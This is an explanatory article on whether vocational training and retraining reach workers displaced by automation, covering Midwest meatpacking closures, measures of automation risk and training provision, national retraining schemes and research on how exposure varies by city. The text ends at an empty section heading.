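# Vocational education and automation: does training reach the places where workers lose jobs?

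## What would it mean for training to match displacement?

Vocational education prepares people for a particular occupation, in schools, colleges or workplaces. Many of its students are young people heading for a first job, but it also serves adults whose jobs have disappeared or are about to change. Automation, the transfer of tasks from people to machines and software, has made training for these adults a public policy question. Governments, companies and researchers propose it as a remedy for workers whose jobs are automated. For the remedy to work, someone who loses a job has to find a course within reach, enter it, and finish with skills an employer will pay for.

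Two meatpacking towns in the American Midwest show what matching training to displacement involves. In June 2024, Tyson Foods closed its pork plant in Perry, Iowa, a town of about 8,000 people where it was the largest employer. Ajaw Koueth had worked at the plant for three years. In the months after the closure, she completed a nursing-assistant course at the community college (a public college that teaches shorter programmes than a university), and a year later she was working in a nursing home, according to Iowa Public Radio's *A central Iowa town gains ground on its road to recovery* (2025).

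Tyson laid off 3,200 workers when it closed its beef plant in Lexington, Nebraska, which has about 10,500 people, on 20 January 2026. The US Department of Labor then awarded the state $1,671,239 for employment and training services, or about $520 for each worker laid off. Before the closure, state agencies had offered advice on retraining, CVs and unemployment benefit in a hall at the county fairgrounds. News Channel Nebraska's *An American Dream at risk* quotes one reaction: "It's not easy, at our age, to go back and start over."

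Koueth's story includes every step that retraining requires, but in Lexington those steps would have to work for thousands of people at once, in a shrinking local economy. Fortune (2025) cites a University of Nebraska estimate that total job losses would reach 7,000, largely in the town and the counties around it. Automation did not cause the closure, which Tyson attributed to a historically small national cattle herd and heavy expected losses on beef. The cause matters a great deal to anyone forecasting the next closure, but much less to a 55-year-old meat cutter, who needs another occupation either way.

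### Risk, loss, provision, take-up and results

Arguments about retraining often slide between five quantities that have to be measured separately.

The first is automation risk, an estimate of how likely machines are to do a job's tasks. *Automation Impacts on China's Polarized Job Market* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) calculates it for whole Chinese cities by multiplying the probability for each occupation by the number of people in that occupation, adding up the products and dividing by the total number of workers. If a town has 600 packers with a probability of 0.9 and 400 nurses with a probability of 0.2, the products are 540 and 80, so the town's automation risk is 620 divided by 1,000, or 62%. This does not mean that 620 people will lose their jobs, because the formula doesn't estimate when jobs would be automated, and an employer who could automate a job may find that the machine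 costs more than the wages it saves.

A related figure, AI exposure, is the share of a job's tasks that current AI could do or speed up. A translator's job can score high whether software replaces the translator or helps them handle twice the work.

Actual job loss can be counted, but the count depends on the definition. *Worker Displacement* (2026), from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, counts workers as displaced if they lost a job because their plant or company closed or moved, there was not enough work, or their employer abolished their position or shift. Automation is not a separate category, so a warehouse worker whose job went to a robot would probably be counted under abolished positions, alongside someone whose employer had merged two offices. If a company automates by not replacing people who retire, no one is counted as displaced. The Bureau's headline figure for 2023 to 2025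 is 3.3 million, which covers only people who had held the job for at least three years. The total is 7.4 million when workers with shorter tenure are included. Neither figure includes the self-employed.

Provision means the schools, teachers, courses and funded places available for training in a region. It can include both upskilling and retraining. Upskilling is learning new skills for the job one already has, as when a packer learns to run a new cutting machine. Retraining, or reskilling, is learning the skills of a different job, as Koueth did. A displaced worker no longer has a job to upskill in, so a region whose employers train their own staff generously may still have little to offer the people those employers let go.

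Take-up is the share of eligible or affected people who enter training. Results are how trainees' employment and pay differ from what they would have been without the training.

An invented example shows how far apart the five can be. A forecast puts 2,000 of a town's jobs at high risk, and employers cut 500. The local college opens 200 retraining places, and 100 displaced workers enrol, so take-up is 20%. A year later, 60 of them have jobs in their new occupation, but 45 of those 60 would have found equally good work without the course. The training therefore made the difference for 15 of the 500 people who lost jobs, though a mayor could truthfully announce 200 new places or a placement rate of 60%. The 45 is the hardest number to obtain, because nobody can observe what the trainees would have done without the course. Evaluators have to estimate it from similar people who did not train.

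### Place, field and time

"Matching" training to displacement can mean several things, and a town can succeed at one while failing at another.

Training matches displacement by place when there is enough of it where jobs disappear. Measuring this requires a boundary for "where". The main American law that funds job-search help and retraining is the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014 (WIOA). The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for that act describe a labour market area as one in which people can live and find work within a reasonable distance, or change jobs without moving house. Researchers often use commuting zones instead, which are groups of US counties within which most people both live and work. Either unit fits the problem better than a town boundary, since Lexington's losses spread into the neighbouring counties. But both can be large, and a course at the far end of a commuting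 zone can be hard to reach without a car. The amount of training also has to be measured against the number of people losing jobs, because a town with an average number of training places per resident will have far too few in the year its main employer leaves.

Training matches displacement by field when courses lead to existing jobs that displaced workers could move into. More courses in meat cutting would not help a town that has lost its packing plant. Under WIOA, state or local boards decide which occupations are in demand, and they may count either existing or projected jobs. Training for projected jobs is riskier. Juhasz (2026), in *How community colleges are evolving to fill local data center jobs*, describes colleges that usually train people for work already available in their communities but are now preparing them for data centres. If the hiring comes later than planned, or goes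 to outsiders, the graduates will hold qualifications for jobs they cannot get.

A well-chosen course can still be unsuitable for the people who need it. Fortune describes Lexington as a place where immigrants who spoke no English and had never finished high school could buy homes and send their children to college. Some of them may need English lessons before they can start training for nursing or electrical work, and a count of places on nursing courses will not show that need.

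A match by time means that training is available before the job ends or soon afterwards. Workers cannot prepare for a closure they do not expect, and the Kansas City Fed reports that many Lexington residents were sceptical when they first heard the news. American law allows an early start if the employer gives warning. Under the U.S. Code, the term "dislocated worker" (WIOA's name for a group that overlaps heavily with displaced workers) includes people who have received notice that they will lose their jobs in a mass layoff or permanent closure, and people at a site that their employer has announced will close within 180 days. If the announced closure is further off, workers without individual notice can get some basic services but not training.

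Employers often give no written notice of layoffs. Of the long-tenured workers displaced between 2023 and 2025, about 45% had written notice, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics. The share was 58% where a plant or company closed or moved and 32% where the reason was insufficient work. Workers are thus less likely to be warned in a slow decline than in a shutdown. But within each of these groups, the Bureau found no statistically significant difference in re-employment between people who had notice and people who did not. Notice gives workers time to train only if there is a course to enter, and colleges need time to hire teachers and buy equipment. A family living on benefits and savings can manage a course of a few months, like Koueth's, but may not be able to manage a two-year degree.

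### The scaling exponent: does provision keep up with city size?

Large cities have more of nearly everything, so a raw count of vocational teachers reveals little about whether a city is well supplied. The usual correction is to divide by population. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2010), in *Urban Scaling and Its Deviations*, argue that this is not enough, because most urban quantities do not grow in simple proportion to population. They describe the relationship with a power law:

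Y = aN^b

Here Y is the quantity of interest, say the number of vocational teachers, and N is the city's population. The constant a sets the general level, and b is the scaling exponent. Dividing both sides by N gives the number of teachers per head, aN^(b−1). If b is 1, the population term drops out and the expected number per head is the same in every city. If b is below 1 (sublinear), the number per head falls as cities get larger, and if b is above 1 (superlinear), it rises.

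| Scaling exponent b | Teachers in a city ten times larger | Teachers per head in the larger city |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 7.1 times as many | 29% fewer |
| 1 | 10 times as many | the same |
| 1.15 | 14.1 times as many | 41% more |

To estimate b, researchers plot the logarithm of Y against the logarithm of N, with one dot for each city, and fit a straight line. The slope of the line is b.

The exponent describes how the number of vocational teachers changes with city size, but not whether there are enough of them. Two countries could both have an exponent of 1.15 even if one had a tenth as many teachers as the other in cities of every size. For example, cities of 100,000 and a million people could have 100 and 1,413 vocational teachers in one country, but 10 and 141 in the other. Whether either country has enough depends on how many people need teaching, which cannot be determined from population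 alone.

This suggests a more useful comparison, between the exponents that describe how the number of teachers and the number of workers at high automation risk grow with city size. If the exponent is 1 for teachers and 1.1 for at-risk workers, every city has the same number of teachers per resident, but a city ten times larger has about 21% fewer teachers per at-risk worker, because 10^(−0.1) is about 0.79.

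A sublinear exponent can reflect an economy of scale rather than a shortage. Bettencourt and colleagues point out that larger cities need less road surface and electrical cable per person, and the same could hold for school buildings. A big city with fewer vocational schools per person may offer just as many places per person if each school is larger, so counting teachers or funded places is safer than counting schools.

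The fitted line is also an average, and individual cities lie above and below it, sometimes far from it. Bettencourt and colleagues treat these deviations as the real measure of local performance. A country could have a reassuring exponent and still contain a city like Lexington. A comparison of many cities at one date also does not show what happens to a single city as it grows, so an exponent of 1.15 across cities does not mean that a town that doubles in size will more than double its number of teachers. *On the relation between transversal and longitudinal scaling in cities* examines this distinction.

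### The misalignment share: do courses fit the jobs?

The scaling exponent concerns quantity and place. For the match by field, the measure is the misalignment share: the share of qualifications that would have to be awarded in other fields to match the expected mix of jobs. Statisticians call it the dissimilarity index, and Strohl, Mabel and Campbell (2024), in *The Great Misalignment*, use it for American commuting zones. For each field, take the percentage of all qualifications awarded in it (supply) and the percentage of expected job openings in it (demand). Find the difference, ignore the sign, add up the differences and halve the total:

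M = ½ × Σ |supply share − demand share|

Take a college that teaches three fields.

| Field | Supply | Demand | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Construction | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| Health care | 20% | 40% | 20 points |

The differences add up to 40 points, and half of that gives a score of 20%. If the college awards 1,000 qualifications a year, it would have to move 200 of them from office work to health care. The total is halved because each of those 200 is counted twice, once as a surplus in office work and once as a shortage in health care. A score of 0% means the two mixes are identical, and 100% means they have no field in common.

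Strohl and colleagues compare shares instead of numbers because some job openings require no further training and many people who earn a qualification already have one. Comparing the number of new qualifications with the number of openings would therefore exaggerate the mismatch. However, a measure based on shares doesn't reflect how many people a college trains. In the example above, a college that awarded ten qualifications a year, three in office work, three in construction and four in health care, would score 0%, a perfect match, even if 3,000 people in its town had just lost their jobs.

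The result also depends on how finely the researcher divides the fields. If "health care" is a single category, a college that trains only dental assistants appears to meet a demand for nursing assistants. Because demand is projected, a low score means that courses fit the jobs forecasters expect, which may not be the jobs that employers end up offering.

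## Why are retraining and lifelong learning proposed as answers to automation?

Training was a standard answer to new machines long before AI. The Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962 set up the first large federal training programme in the United States, partly to help workers through automation, and 1.9 million people took part between 1963 and 1972. *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining* (Jacobs, 2025) reports that men typically trained as machine-shop workers, car mechanics or welders, and women for clerical work. Computers later took over many clerical jobs. People still usually argue for retraining on the grounds that it can help workers through automation, and still worry that the jobs workers train for will be automated too.

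### From lost tasks to public money

The argument for retraining starts with the tasks that automation takes over. When software does a bookkeeper's calculations, the firm needs fewer bookkeepers. Its costs also fall, so it can sell more or charge less, and its customers have money left to spend on other things. Somebody also has to build and maintain the software. Demand for labour therefore moves to other work. In *AI & the Retraining Challenge*, Jacobs describes how computers and industrial robots displaced clerks, bookkeepers and assembly-line workers in the United States, while demand grew for software engineers and data analysts at the top of the labour market and for shop, restaurant and care workers at the bottom.

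A laid-off bookkeeper could start a restaurant job tomorrow but would need new skills to work as a data analyst, and retraining is meant to provide them. Brookings' *Looking towards the future* (2020) argues that both displaced workers and new entrants will have to invest in skills that complement the new technologies.

If a course raises a worker's pay by more than it costs, the worker or the employer already has a reason to buy it. The case for public funding therefore depends on explaining why they often don't.

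One explanation is that workers have trouble borrowing to retrain. People who have just lost a job need a course when they can least afford one, and fees may be the smaller part of the cost. Someone who gives up $20,000 in wages to take a $4,000 course needs $24,000. A bank will charge a lot for such a loan or refuse it, because it can't repossess a nursing qualification the way it can a house if the borrower stops paying.

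Poor information also holds people back. A meat cutter may not know whether welding or nursing will pay better in five years, or which college teaches either well. Jacobs's essay cites research by David Deming and colleagues, who count about 75,000 programmes from 7,000 WIOA-eligible providers, in more than 700 occupational fields. The websites describing these programmes often lack comparable figures on results. A good adviser might help a worker choose among them in a way that more money would not.

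Employers also have a reason not to pay for training that workers could take to another firm. In 1964 the economist Gary Becker distinguished general training, which is useful to many firms, from specific training, which is useful only to the firm that provides it. Suppose a general course costs an employer $5,000 and makes a worker worth $3,000 more a year to any firm in the trade. If the employer raises the worker's pay by $1,000, a rival that spent nothing on training can offer $2,000 above the original pay and still gain $1,000 a year. Becker concluded that workers would have to pay for general training themselves, often by accepting low wages while they learned, so the problem of credit remains.

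Many employers still pay for general skills. Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke explained that this happens because labour markets are less competitive than Becker's model assumes. It is hard for workers to change jobs and for rival firms to tell how good another firm's workers are. The fear of losing trained staff therefore leads employers to provide less training, but not to stop providing it.

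Part of the gain from training goes to the public. When someone moves from unemployment benefit into a decent job, the state collects more tax and pays out less, but neither the worker nor the employer has much reason to consider this public gain.

This suggests that people left to themselves will buy too little training. Governments may still fund the wrong training, however, and the results of public retraining in American evaluations have mostly been disappointing.

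### Will there be jobs to retrain for?

The argument for retraining assumes that enough suitable jobs remain. People who retrain usually want a secure job with better pay, not just any job. Jacobs accepts that earlier technologies eventually created more jobs than they destroyed, but points to evidence that they reduced the number of skilled jobs open to displaced workers for years at a time. Deming and colleagues estimate that about 40% of WIOA trainees are preparing for low-wage support roles. One of the most common is nursing assistant, which pays less than $25,000 a year and is the occupation Ajaw Koueth entered after the plant in Perry closed.

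Training can also change who gets a good job without adding to the number of good jobs. If a region has 100 openings for technicians and 300 qualified applicants, training another 50 people means that 350 compete for the same 100 jobs. Jacobs raises this objection even against sector programmes, which have a better record than most public retraining. These programmes work with employers in one growing industry to train people and place them directly in jobs there. The objection no longer applies where employers leave posts empty because nobody has the skills. So a college needs to know why local vacancies are unfilled, as well as how many there are.

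AI makes the premise harder to rely on. The economists' models summarised in Anthropic (2026) range from modest growth to scenarios in which output doubles and wages collapse. Some forecasters now expect AI to outperform human experts at almost every intellectual task within a few years. Others expect slower change because firms must reorganise, regulators must agree and customers must accept the result.

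A worker who invests $24,000 in retraining and then earns $6,000 more a year breaks even after four years. If automation is rapid and AI takes over the new job after two years, the worker is $12,000 worse off, however good the course was. A course that costs $6,000 in fees and lost wages and brings the same raise pays for itself after one year. Rapid automation therefore favours short courses and jobs that require someone to be physically present. Care and teaching are candidates, since both already have worker shortages in the United States. But if many former accountants and programmers move into care, they will put downward pressure on wages there, and existing care workers will bear part of the cost.

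If institutions slow automation, long courses have time to pay for themselves and many older workers can reach retirement without retraining. Jacobs supports part of this view, arguing that employers may be unable or unwilling to automate a job even when it is technically possible. But slow adoption also makes courses harder to plan, because a college has to guess whether employers will cut an automatable job after, say, ten years or never cut it at all. Jacobs reports that workers very often retrain from one occupation susceptible to automation into another.

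Retraining is most useful when automation displaces people gradually and their new jobs last long enough to repay the cost of the course. If the fastest forecasts are right, retraining can still help some people, but most of the help would have to come from income support.

### How the main proposals work

The American individual training account is a voucher. An eligible worker chooses an approved course and the local workforce system pays for it. Congress introduced the accounts in 1998, partly to give workers a choice that earlier programmes had denied them. According to Jacobs's essay, the system now provides about 200,000 vouchers a year for about $500 million. That is about $2,500 each, which may cover a short course but does not replace lost wages. Vouchers also leave the worker to choose among those 75,000 programmes.

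Singapore's SkillsFuture gives citizens training credits whether or not they have lost a job. In 2016 the government gave everyone aged 25 or over S$500 to spend on approved courses, which could pay for an introduction to spreadsheets but was hardly enough to train for a new occupation. In May 2024 it added S$4,000 for citizens aged 40 or over, to spend on a narrower list of courses chosen for their value in the job market. Since 2025 it has also paid people in that age group an allowance while they take selected full-time courses. The allowance is half their previous average income, up to S$3,000 a month, for a lifetime maximum of 24 months. It replaces some of the income people lose while training, which American vouchers do not cover. In 2026 the government added an allowance of S$300 a month for part-time study.

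England is trying a loan instead. Under its Lifelong Learning Entitlement, adults up to the age of 60 will be able to borrow the equivalent of four years' university tuition fees for full courses or separate modules that start from January 2027. A loan solves the problem for someone who couldn't otherwise borrow for training and is confident of higher pay afterwards, but a 55-year-old with ten years left to work may well decide that the debt isn't worth it.

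England had earlier built a scheme specifically to respond to automation, the National Retraining Scheme. The government announced it in 2017 and developed it with the main employers' federation and the national trade union body. Its first service, a website called Get Help to Retrain, opened in the Liverpool area in 2019. It helped people list their skills, find other occupations that used them and look for courses. The trial was for working adults aged 24 or over who had no degree and earned less than a set wage. In October 2020 ministers folded the scheme into the broader National Skills Fund, before it became a national service. Two of the offers associated with that fund were still available in 2025–26. One was free courses at roughly A-level standard, mainly for adults who lack such a qualification, are unemployed or earn little. The other was Skills Bootcamps, which last up to 16 weeks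 and lead to a job interview.

The trial's entry rules show how hard it is to aim a programme at predicted risk. Officials could not know which workers would lose their jobs to automation, so they used low pay and the lack of a degree as stand-ins. These were reasonable when the typical threatened worker packed boxes or processed forms. Jacobs now expects the greatest near-term risk in jobs done almost entirely on a computer, including jobs that graduates hope to get at consultancies and law firms, and the English rules would have excluded many of these people.

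California's Employment Training Panel uses a small payroll tax to reimburse firms for approved training. Because contributing firms share the cost, an employer loses less when a trained worker leaves for a rival. Marian Negoita and Annelies Goger, whose evaluation Brookings summarises, found that firms with up to 50 employees received less than half of the approved money, although they make up the vast majority of firms in the state. Most applicants need a consultant to complete the paperwork, and small firms can't easily afford one. Negoita and Goger also linked funding to a 22% increase in jobs and work sites over two years, but companies that apply for training money may already be planning to expand. The subsidy pays mostly for upskilling, so it may prevent some layoffs but does little for displaced workers.

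Apprenticeships combine paid work with teaching, so the trainee has an income and the employer has a direct interest in what the course covers. They can also be expensive for the employer. Earlier research cited in *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Life-Cycle* (Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues, 2015) found that 60% of Swiss training firms made a net gain from their apprentices, while 93% of German ones bore a net cost. But half of the German apprentices stayed with their firms for at least a year afterwards, compared with 36% in Switzerland. This fits the idea that employers will pay for general skills if they expect trained workers to stay. Apprenticeships are difficult for displaced adults to find because they need an employer who is hiring, which a town lacks after its main plant closes. They made up only 2% of WIOA training in 2023–24, according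 to Jacobs's essay.

### One AI company's position

In June 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, published a US policy framework in which the role of retraining depends on the unemployment rate. For unemployment of about 5%, Anthropic proposes grants for training connected to particular employers and sectors, and tax credits for companies that move staff into substantially different roles when they adopt AI. It also proposes investment accounts, eventually for every American, that people could use for retraining, relocation or a new credential. Anthropic concedes that these accounts would grow too slowly to help with job losses in the near future.

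At about 10% unemployment, Anthropic would add longer unemployment insurance, subsidised retraining and relocation help for workers in the worst-hit industries. It would also support rules to slow the pace of displacement, provided they applied to every firm. If unemployment passed its historical peaks, the company would shift its emphasis to replacing income. It acknowledges that retraining, job matching and relocation help may fail to restore full employment if AI becomes a general substitute for human labour.

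This position comes from Anthropic, which sells the technology in question. The company says AI companies should pay their fair share and names taxes on AI use as a possible source of revenue, but it does not endorse any particular tax. Tying the response to the national unemployment rate could leave a devastated town like Lexington in the mildest tier, because the plant closure there barely moved that rate. Anthropic also recommends watching wages, underemployment and labour force participation, but national averages of those would hide the damage in Lexington too.

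### Do vocational skills go out of date too quickly?

Most retraining teaches a particular occupation, and some economists doubt that this prepares people well for fast technical change. General education, in subjects such as mathematics and languages, may leave people better able to learn new skills. Haslberger and Bajka (2025), in *Subjective Technology Risk and Education Preferences*, describe two views of vocational education, as a "dead end" or a "safe haven". They surveyed 11,508 people in seven European countries and found that those who feared losing their jobs for lack of technological skills were more likely to prefer the vocational route. This is evidence of what worried people believe, but it doesn't show whether they are right.

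Hanushek and colleagues provide the best-known evidence for the pessimistic view. They used a survey from 1994 to 1998 that recorded men's education, employment and literacy scores, and concentrated on 11 countries with large vocational systems. Their method was to measure the employment gap between men with general and vocational education and see how it changed with age. In the simplest version, the gap in percentage points is:

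gap = −6.9 + 2.1 × (age − 16) / 10

At 16, men with a general education were 6.9 percentage points less likely to have a job than men with a vocational education. They caught up at about 49, and by 60 they were 2.3 points more likely to have a job. When the estimates included literacy scores, they caught up at 54.

The survey compared older and younger men at a single moment, which is an obvious weakness. The 60-year-olds had gone to school decades earlier, when different kinds of people may have chosen vocational courses. Hanushek and colleagues had to assume that the differences between vocational and other students had not changed in ways their controls missed. They found no sign of a large change, but could not rule one out.

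Another possible explanation was that men in manual trades retired early because they were physically worn out. To test this, the team used a 2006 German survey with 118,604 usable records and excluded occupations in which most workers often stood. The pattern remained, with men who had a general education starting 13.6 points behind, catching up at 43 and leading by 11.5 points at 65.

They also matched 3,417 men who lost jobs in Austrian plant closures between 1982 and 1988 with 21,504 similar men who did not. Relative to their matches, blue-collar workers recovered better than white-collar workers below age 50 and worse above it. The Austrian records did not include education, so the researchers used blue-collar work as a proxy for vocational education. Only about 13% of white-collar workers had a clearly general education, so much of the comparison was between two groups with vocational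 training. A calculation using absolute employment rates found no difference between the groups at ages 50 to 55.

The pattern reappeared when Hampf and Woessmann (2016) repeated the analysis in *Vocational vs. General Education and Employment over the Life-Cycle*, using 2011–12 survey data from ten countries with large vocational systems. The early vocational advantage was 10 points, and it reversed at age 48. In Austria, Denmark and Germany, where apprenticeships are common, it reversed at 44.

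Researchers disagree about whether apprenticeships make the later disadvantage worse. In *Vocational Education and Employment*, Forster, Bol and van de Werfhorst (2016) used the same survey and also found that vocational graduates were less likely to be employed late in their careers, but the size of the penalty had no systematic relation to how vocational a country's education system was. In a later article, *Is more vocational education the answer?*, they argued that strong apprenticeship systems offer some protection. Hampf and Woessmann attribute the disagreement to the other team's index of vocational systems and its inclusion of countries where the survey does not clearly identify the type of education. Because very few countries have large apprenticeship systems, such choices can easily change the result.

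Silliman and Virtanen (2022) deal more convincingly with the problem of who chooses which course. Finland allocates places in upper secondary schools centrally, so they could compare similar teenagers who fell just either side of an admission cut-off, some of whom went to vocational schools and others to general ones. On simple averages, the general students overtook the vocational ones at 27 or 28, and by 33 they were earning €4,000 a year more, according to VoxEU, an economics site. Near the cut-offs, however, admission to the vocational track raised income, and the gain lasted at least into the mid-thirties. Admission did not make people more likely to work in jobs at risk from automation or offshoring.

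The Finnish participants were still too young to test a crossover at age 49. Their earnings are harder to reconcile with the pessimistic view, because Hanushek and colleagues found that Germans with a general education began to earn more than those with a vocational education at about age 30. However, the countries differ, and the Finnish result applies to students on the borderline between the two tracks. A student who strongly prefers academic work might well do worse on a vocational course.

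Vocational programmes also prepare people for occupations with very different automation risks. *Automation risks of vocational training programs and early careers in the Netherlands* (2024) followed Dutch graduates for ten years after they left vocational education. Health and care programmes carried the lowest automation risk, while secretarial and administrative programmes carried some of the highest. Graduates of riskier programmes started on lower wages, but their wages did not grow more slowly, and they were not consistently more likely to be out of work.

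Vocational courses can change as well. About 65% of German workers have vocational training, and Lipowski, Salomons and Zierahn (2025) tracked 50 years of changes to what German trainees learn. Salomons and co-authors conclude that new skills within existing occupations are central to meeting changes in demand. New apprentices learn from the updated curriculum, but a machinist who qualified in 1990 has to go back for more training to learn the same skills. Hanushek and colleagues found that 30% of men with a vocational education had received career-related training in the previous year, compared with 37% of those with a general education. In the apprenticeship countries, the gap widened with age.

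## Where are the jobs most exposed to automation?

A government that wants courses ready before jobs disappear has to guess where the losses will be. Researchers usually draw the map with the calculation that Chen and colleagues used for Chinese cities, which weights each occupation's score, its estimated probability of automation, by its share of local jobs:

R = Σ p(j) × s(j)

Here p(j) is the score for occupation j, s(j) is its share of the city's workers, and R is the city's automation risk.

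Suppose a cashier's job has a 0.9 probability of being automated and a software developer's job has a 0.1 probability. A small city where 70% of workers are cashiers and 30% are developers has a risk of 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%. A larger city with 40% cashiers and 60% developers has a risk of 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42%.

A cashier gets the same score everywhere, so the cities' results differ only because their mix of jobs differs. The formula leaves out wage differences, although a supermarket that pays high wages has more reason to install self-service tills than one that pays low wages. An error in the score for cashiers also affects the result for every city on the map that employs them.

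### 47% or 9%?

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, two Oxford researchers, produced the best-known scores of automation risk in 2013. With a group of machine-learning experts, they judged whether computers could do the work of each of 70 occupations. They then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to about 700 occupations, based on the abilities each one requires. They counted a job as high-risk if its probability of automation was above 0.7, and found that 47% of US employment was in high-risk jobs. In 2016 a study for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, put the share at 9%.

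The results differ mainly because Frey and Osborne scored whole occupations, while the OECD study used a survey in which individual workers described their tasks. People with the same job title often do different things. Suppose a town has 100 bookkeepers and the occupation scores 0.9. Frey and Osborne's method counts all 100 as high-risk. But if 85 of them also spend much of the week advising clients, which the software of the time did badly, a method based on each worker's own tasks might count only 15. In *Small cities face greater impact from automation*, Frank, Sun and colleagues (2017) describe the disagreement as one about how far machines replace routine skills and how far they make non-routine and communication skills more valuable.

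The total also depends on the cut-off. A job with a probability of 0.71 counts in full and one with 0.69 doesn't count at all, so small changes in the scores can move millions of jobs in or out of the total.

Neither figure reflects today's AI. Frey and Osborne made their judgements almost a decade before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the OECD study relied on a survey of workers from the early 2010s. The OECD's *Beyond automation* (2024) uses newer expert ratings, but these cover technology available at the end of 2021, shortly before ChatGPT. It counts an occupation as high-risk if more than a quarter of its skills and abilities are highly automatable, and estimates that 12% of workers in OECD regions are in such occupations.

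### Why small American cities looked more exposed

Frank and colleagues applied Frey and Osborne's probabilities to employment in 380 US metropolitan areas in 2014. The average probability of automation was between one-half and three-quarters in every city. These averages are not comparable with Frey and Osborne's national figure of 47%, which is the share of jobs above a cut-off probability. For example, a job with a probability of 0.5 counts as half a job in a city's total but is not included in the 47%.

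On average, a city ten times larger had an automation risk 3.2 percentage points lower. With the more cautious OECD scores, the difference shrank to 1.24 points. City size explained only 28% of the variation even with Frey and Osborne's scores, so it could not reliably predict the risk in any particular city. Napa, in California, had a higher risk than expected from its size, income, education levels and skills, while Boulder, in Colorado, had a lower one.

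The explanation that Frank and colleagues offer has to do with occupational variety. A town of 50,000 people needs cashiers, teachers and mechanics, but it may not have enough work for a full-time mathematician. A big city has more kinds of jobs. One might expect its workers to be spread more evenly among them as well, but the researchers found the opposite. They measured evenness with normalised Shannon entropy:

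H = −Σ s(j) log s(j) / log n

In this formula, n is the number of occupations. With two occupations, H is 1 if each has half the workers and about 0.47 if one has 90% of them. H was lower in large cities, where there were more occupations but workers were more concentrated in some of them.

A city's exposure depended on the type of job concentrated there. Concentration alone does not protect a city, as Detroit's dependence on car manufacturing showed. Highly specialised technical occupations, such as chemist and mathematician, had a scaling exponent of 1.39, so a city ten times larger had about 25 times as many of these workers, or 2.5 times as many per head. The exponent was 1.08 for managers and 0.94 for entertainment and service jobs. Frey and Osborne had given technical and managerial jobs low probabilities of automation, so the concentration of these jobs in large cities lowered the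 average probability there.

Cashiers did most to widen the gap in automation exposure between small and large cities, because they scored as easy to automate and were more common in small cities. Software developers also widened it, because they scored as safe and were more common in large cities. Primary school teachers narrowed it, because they scored as safe and were relatively common in small cities.

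A statistical model based on city size, income, education and the specialisation of local skills explained 66% of the variation in automation risk between cities. Without the measures of specialisation, it explained 53%. Both risk and specialisation are calculated from the same list of local jobs, so some relationship between them is almost inevitable, and the result doesn't establish that specialisation protects a city.

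Frank and colleagues also calculated that the link with city size would disappear only if the scores were off by more than 50%. That is reassuring if the errors are spread across all kinds of occupations, but much less so if they fall mainly on the technical and analytical jobs that made large cities look safe, which are the jobs where generative AI has proved most capable.

### The same jobs with new scores

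The two invented cities show the effect of a change in technology when everyone stays in the same job. Suppose generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, could do much of a developer's work but little of a cashier's.

| Scores used | Small city: 70% cashiers, 30% developers | Large city: 40% cashiers, 60% developers |
|---|---|---|
| Older automation: cashiers 0.9, developers 0.1 | 66% | 42% |
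| Generative AI: cashiers 0.2, developers 0.8 | 38% | 56% |

A reversal of this kind appeared in American data before ChatGPT. In *The Dynamic Resilience of Urban Labour Networks*, Feng and Rutherford (2022) linked occupations that need similar skills in about 380 US cities. They gave extra weight to occupations with many workers and many close neighbours in the network, because they assumed technology spreads between similar jobs, as self-driving systems might spread from lorries to tractors. With Frey and Osborne's probabilities, the weighted risk was lower in larger cities. With the economist Michael Webb's AI scores, which measure how closely the wording of AI patents matches descriptions of each occupation's tasks, exposure was higher in larger cities (correlation 0.40). Webb's scores for robots and software had no clear relationship with city size.

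The think tank Brookings has mapped exposure to automation in the United States several times. Its January 2019 report, which covered automation in general, pointed to small and rural communities with many jobs in manufacturing, transport, farming and retail. Later that year, *What jobs are affected by AI?* (Muro, Whiton and Maxim, 2019) used Webb's AI scores and found that AI affected a very different range of workers from robots and software. Even so, according to Brookings, the places with high AI scores included Bakersfield, a farming and logistics centre in California, and manufacturing centres such as Detroit and Louisville.

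Brookings' *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts will likely differ* lists San Jose, San Francisco, New York and Washington among the most exposed places. Generative AI could affect at least half the tasks of 43% of workers in San Jose, compared with 31% in Las Vegas. Durham, North Carolina, is also among the most exposed, although Feng and Rutherford had identified it on the older scores as one of several university towns that were unusually safe for their size. Its researchers and other professionals were hard to replace with the machines that Frey and Osborne had in mind, but much of their work is now exposed to generative AI.

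Across the OECD, 13% of workers outside capital-city regions were at high risk from older forms of automation in 2022, compared with 7% in capital-city regions, according to the OECD's *AI and automation are shifting skills and deepening regional labour shortages*. In Europe, the share was about 9% in rural areas and 4% in cities. Manufacturing explains much of this gap. In the European countries the OECD examined, a third of manufacturing jobs were at high risk, several times the share in any other industry.

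The OECD counts workers as exposed to generative AI if the technology could halve the time needed for at least 20% of their tasks. By this definition, 32% of urban workers and 21% of other workers were exposed. Workers are "highly exposed" if the same saving is possible on at least half of their tasks, but this category also allows for software that companies could easily build around the AI models. Greater London had the lowest automation risk of any region, at under 1%, and the highest share of highly exposed workers, at 77%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because automation risk concerns skills that machines could replace, while generative AI exposure concerns tasks that software could speed up. La Guajira in Colombia had the highest automation risk, at almost 29%, and the lowest generative AI exposure in its country. Some places, including Sicily and Andalusia, scored low on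 both measures.

Exposure to generative AI is only somewhat higher in American cities than in the countryside. Brookings puts it at 35% in metropolitan areas and 30% outside them. Every county has payroll clerks and receptionists, so a rural college that plans only for robots would miss many local workers whose jobs generative AI could change.

Both maps are also ageing, because they rely on ratings from 2023, when the language models in question were early versions of ChatGPT. AI's score on one software engineering benchmark rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024, according to *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). Occupations that depend on long pieces of computer work may therefore deserve much higher exposure scores now. The low scores of jobs such as meatpacking will probably stay accurate for longer, because language models alone can't cut meat.

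### Which exposed workers could find other work?

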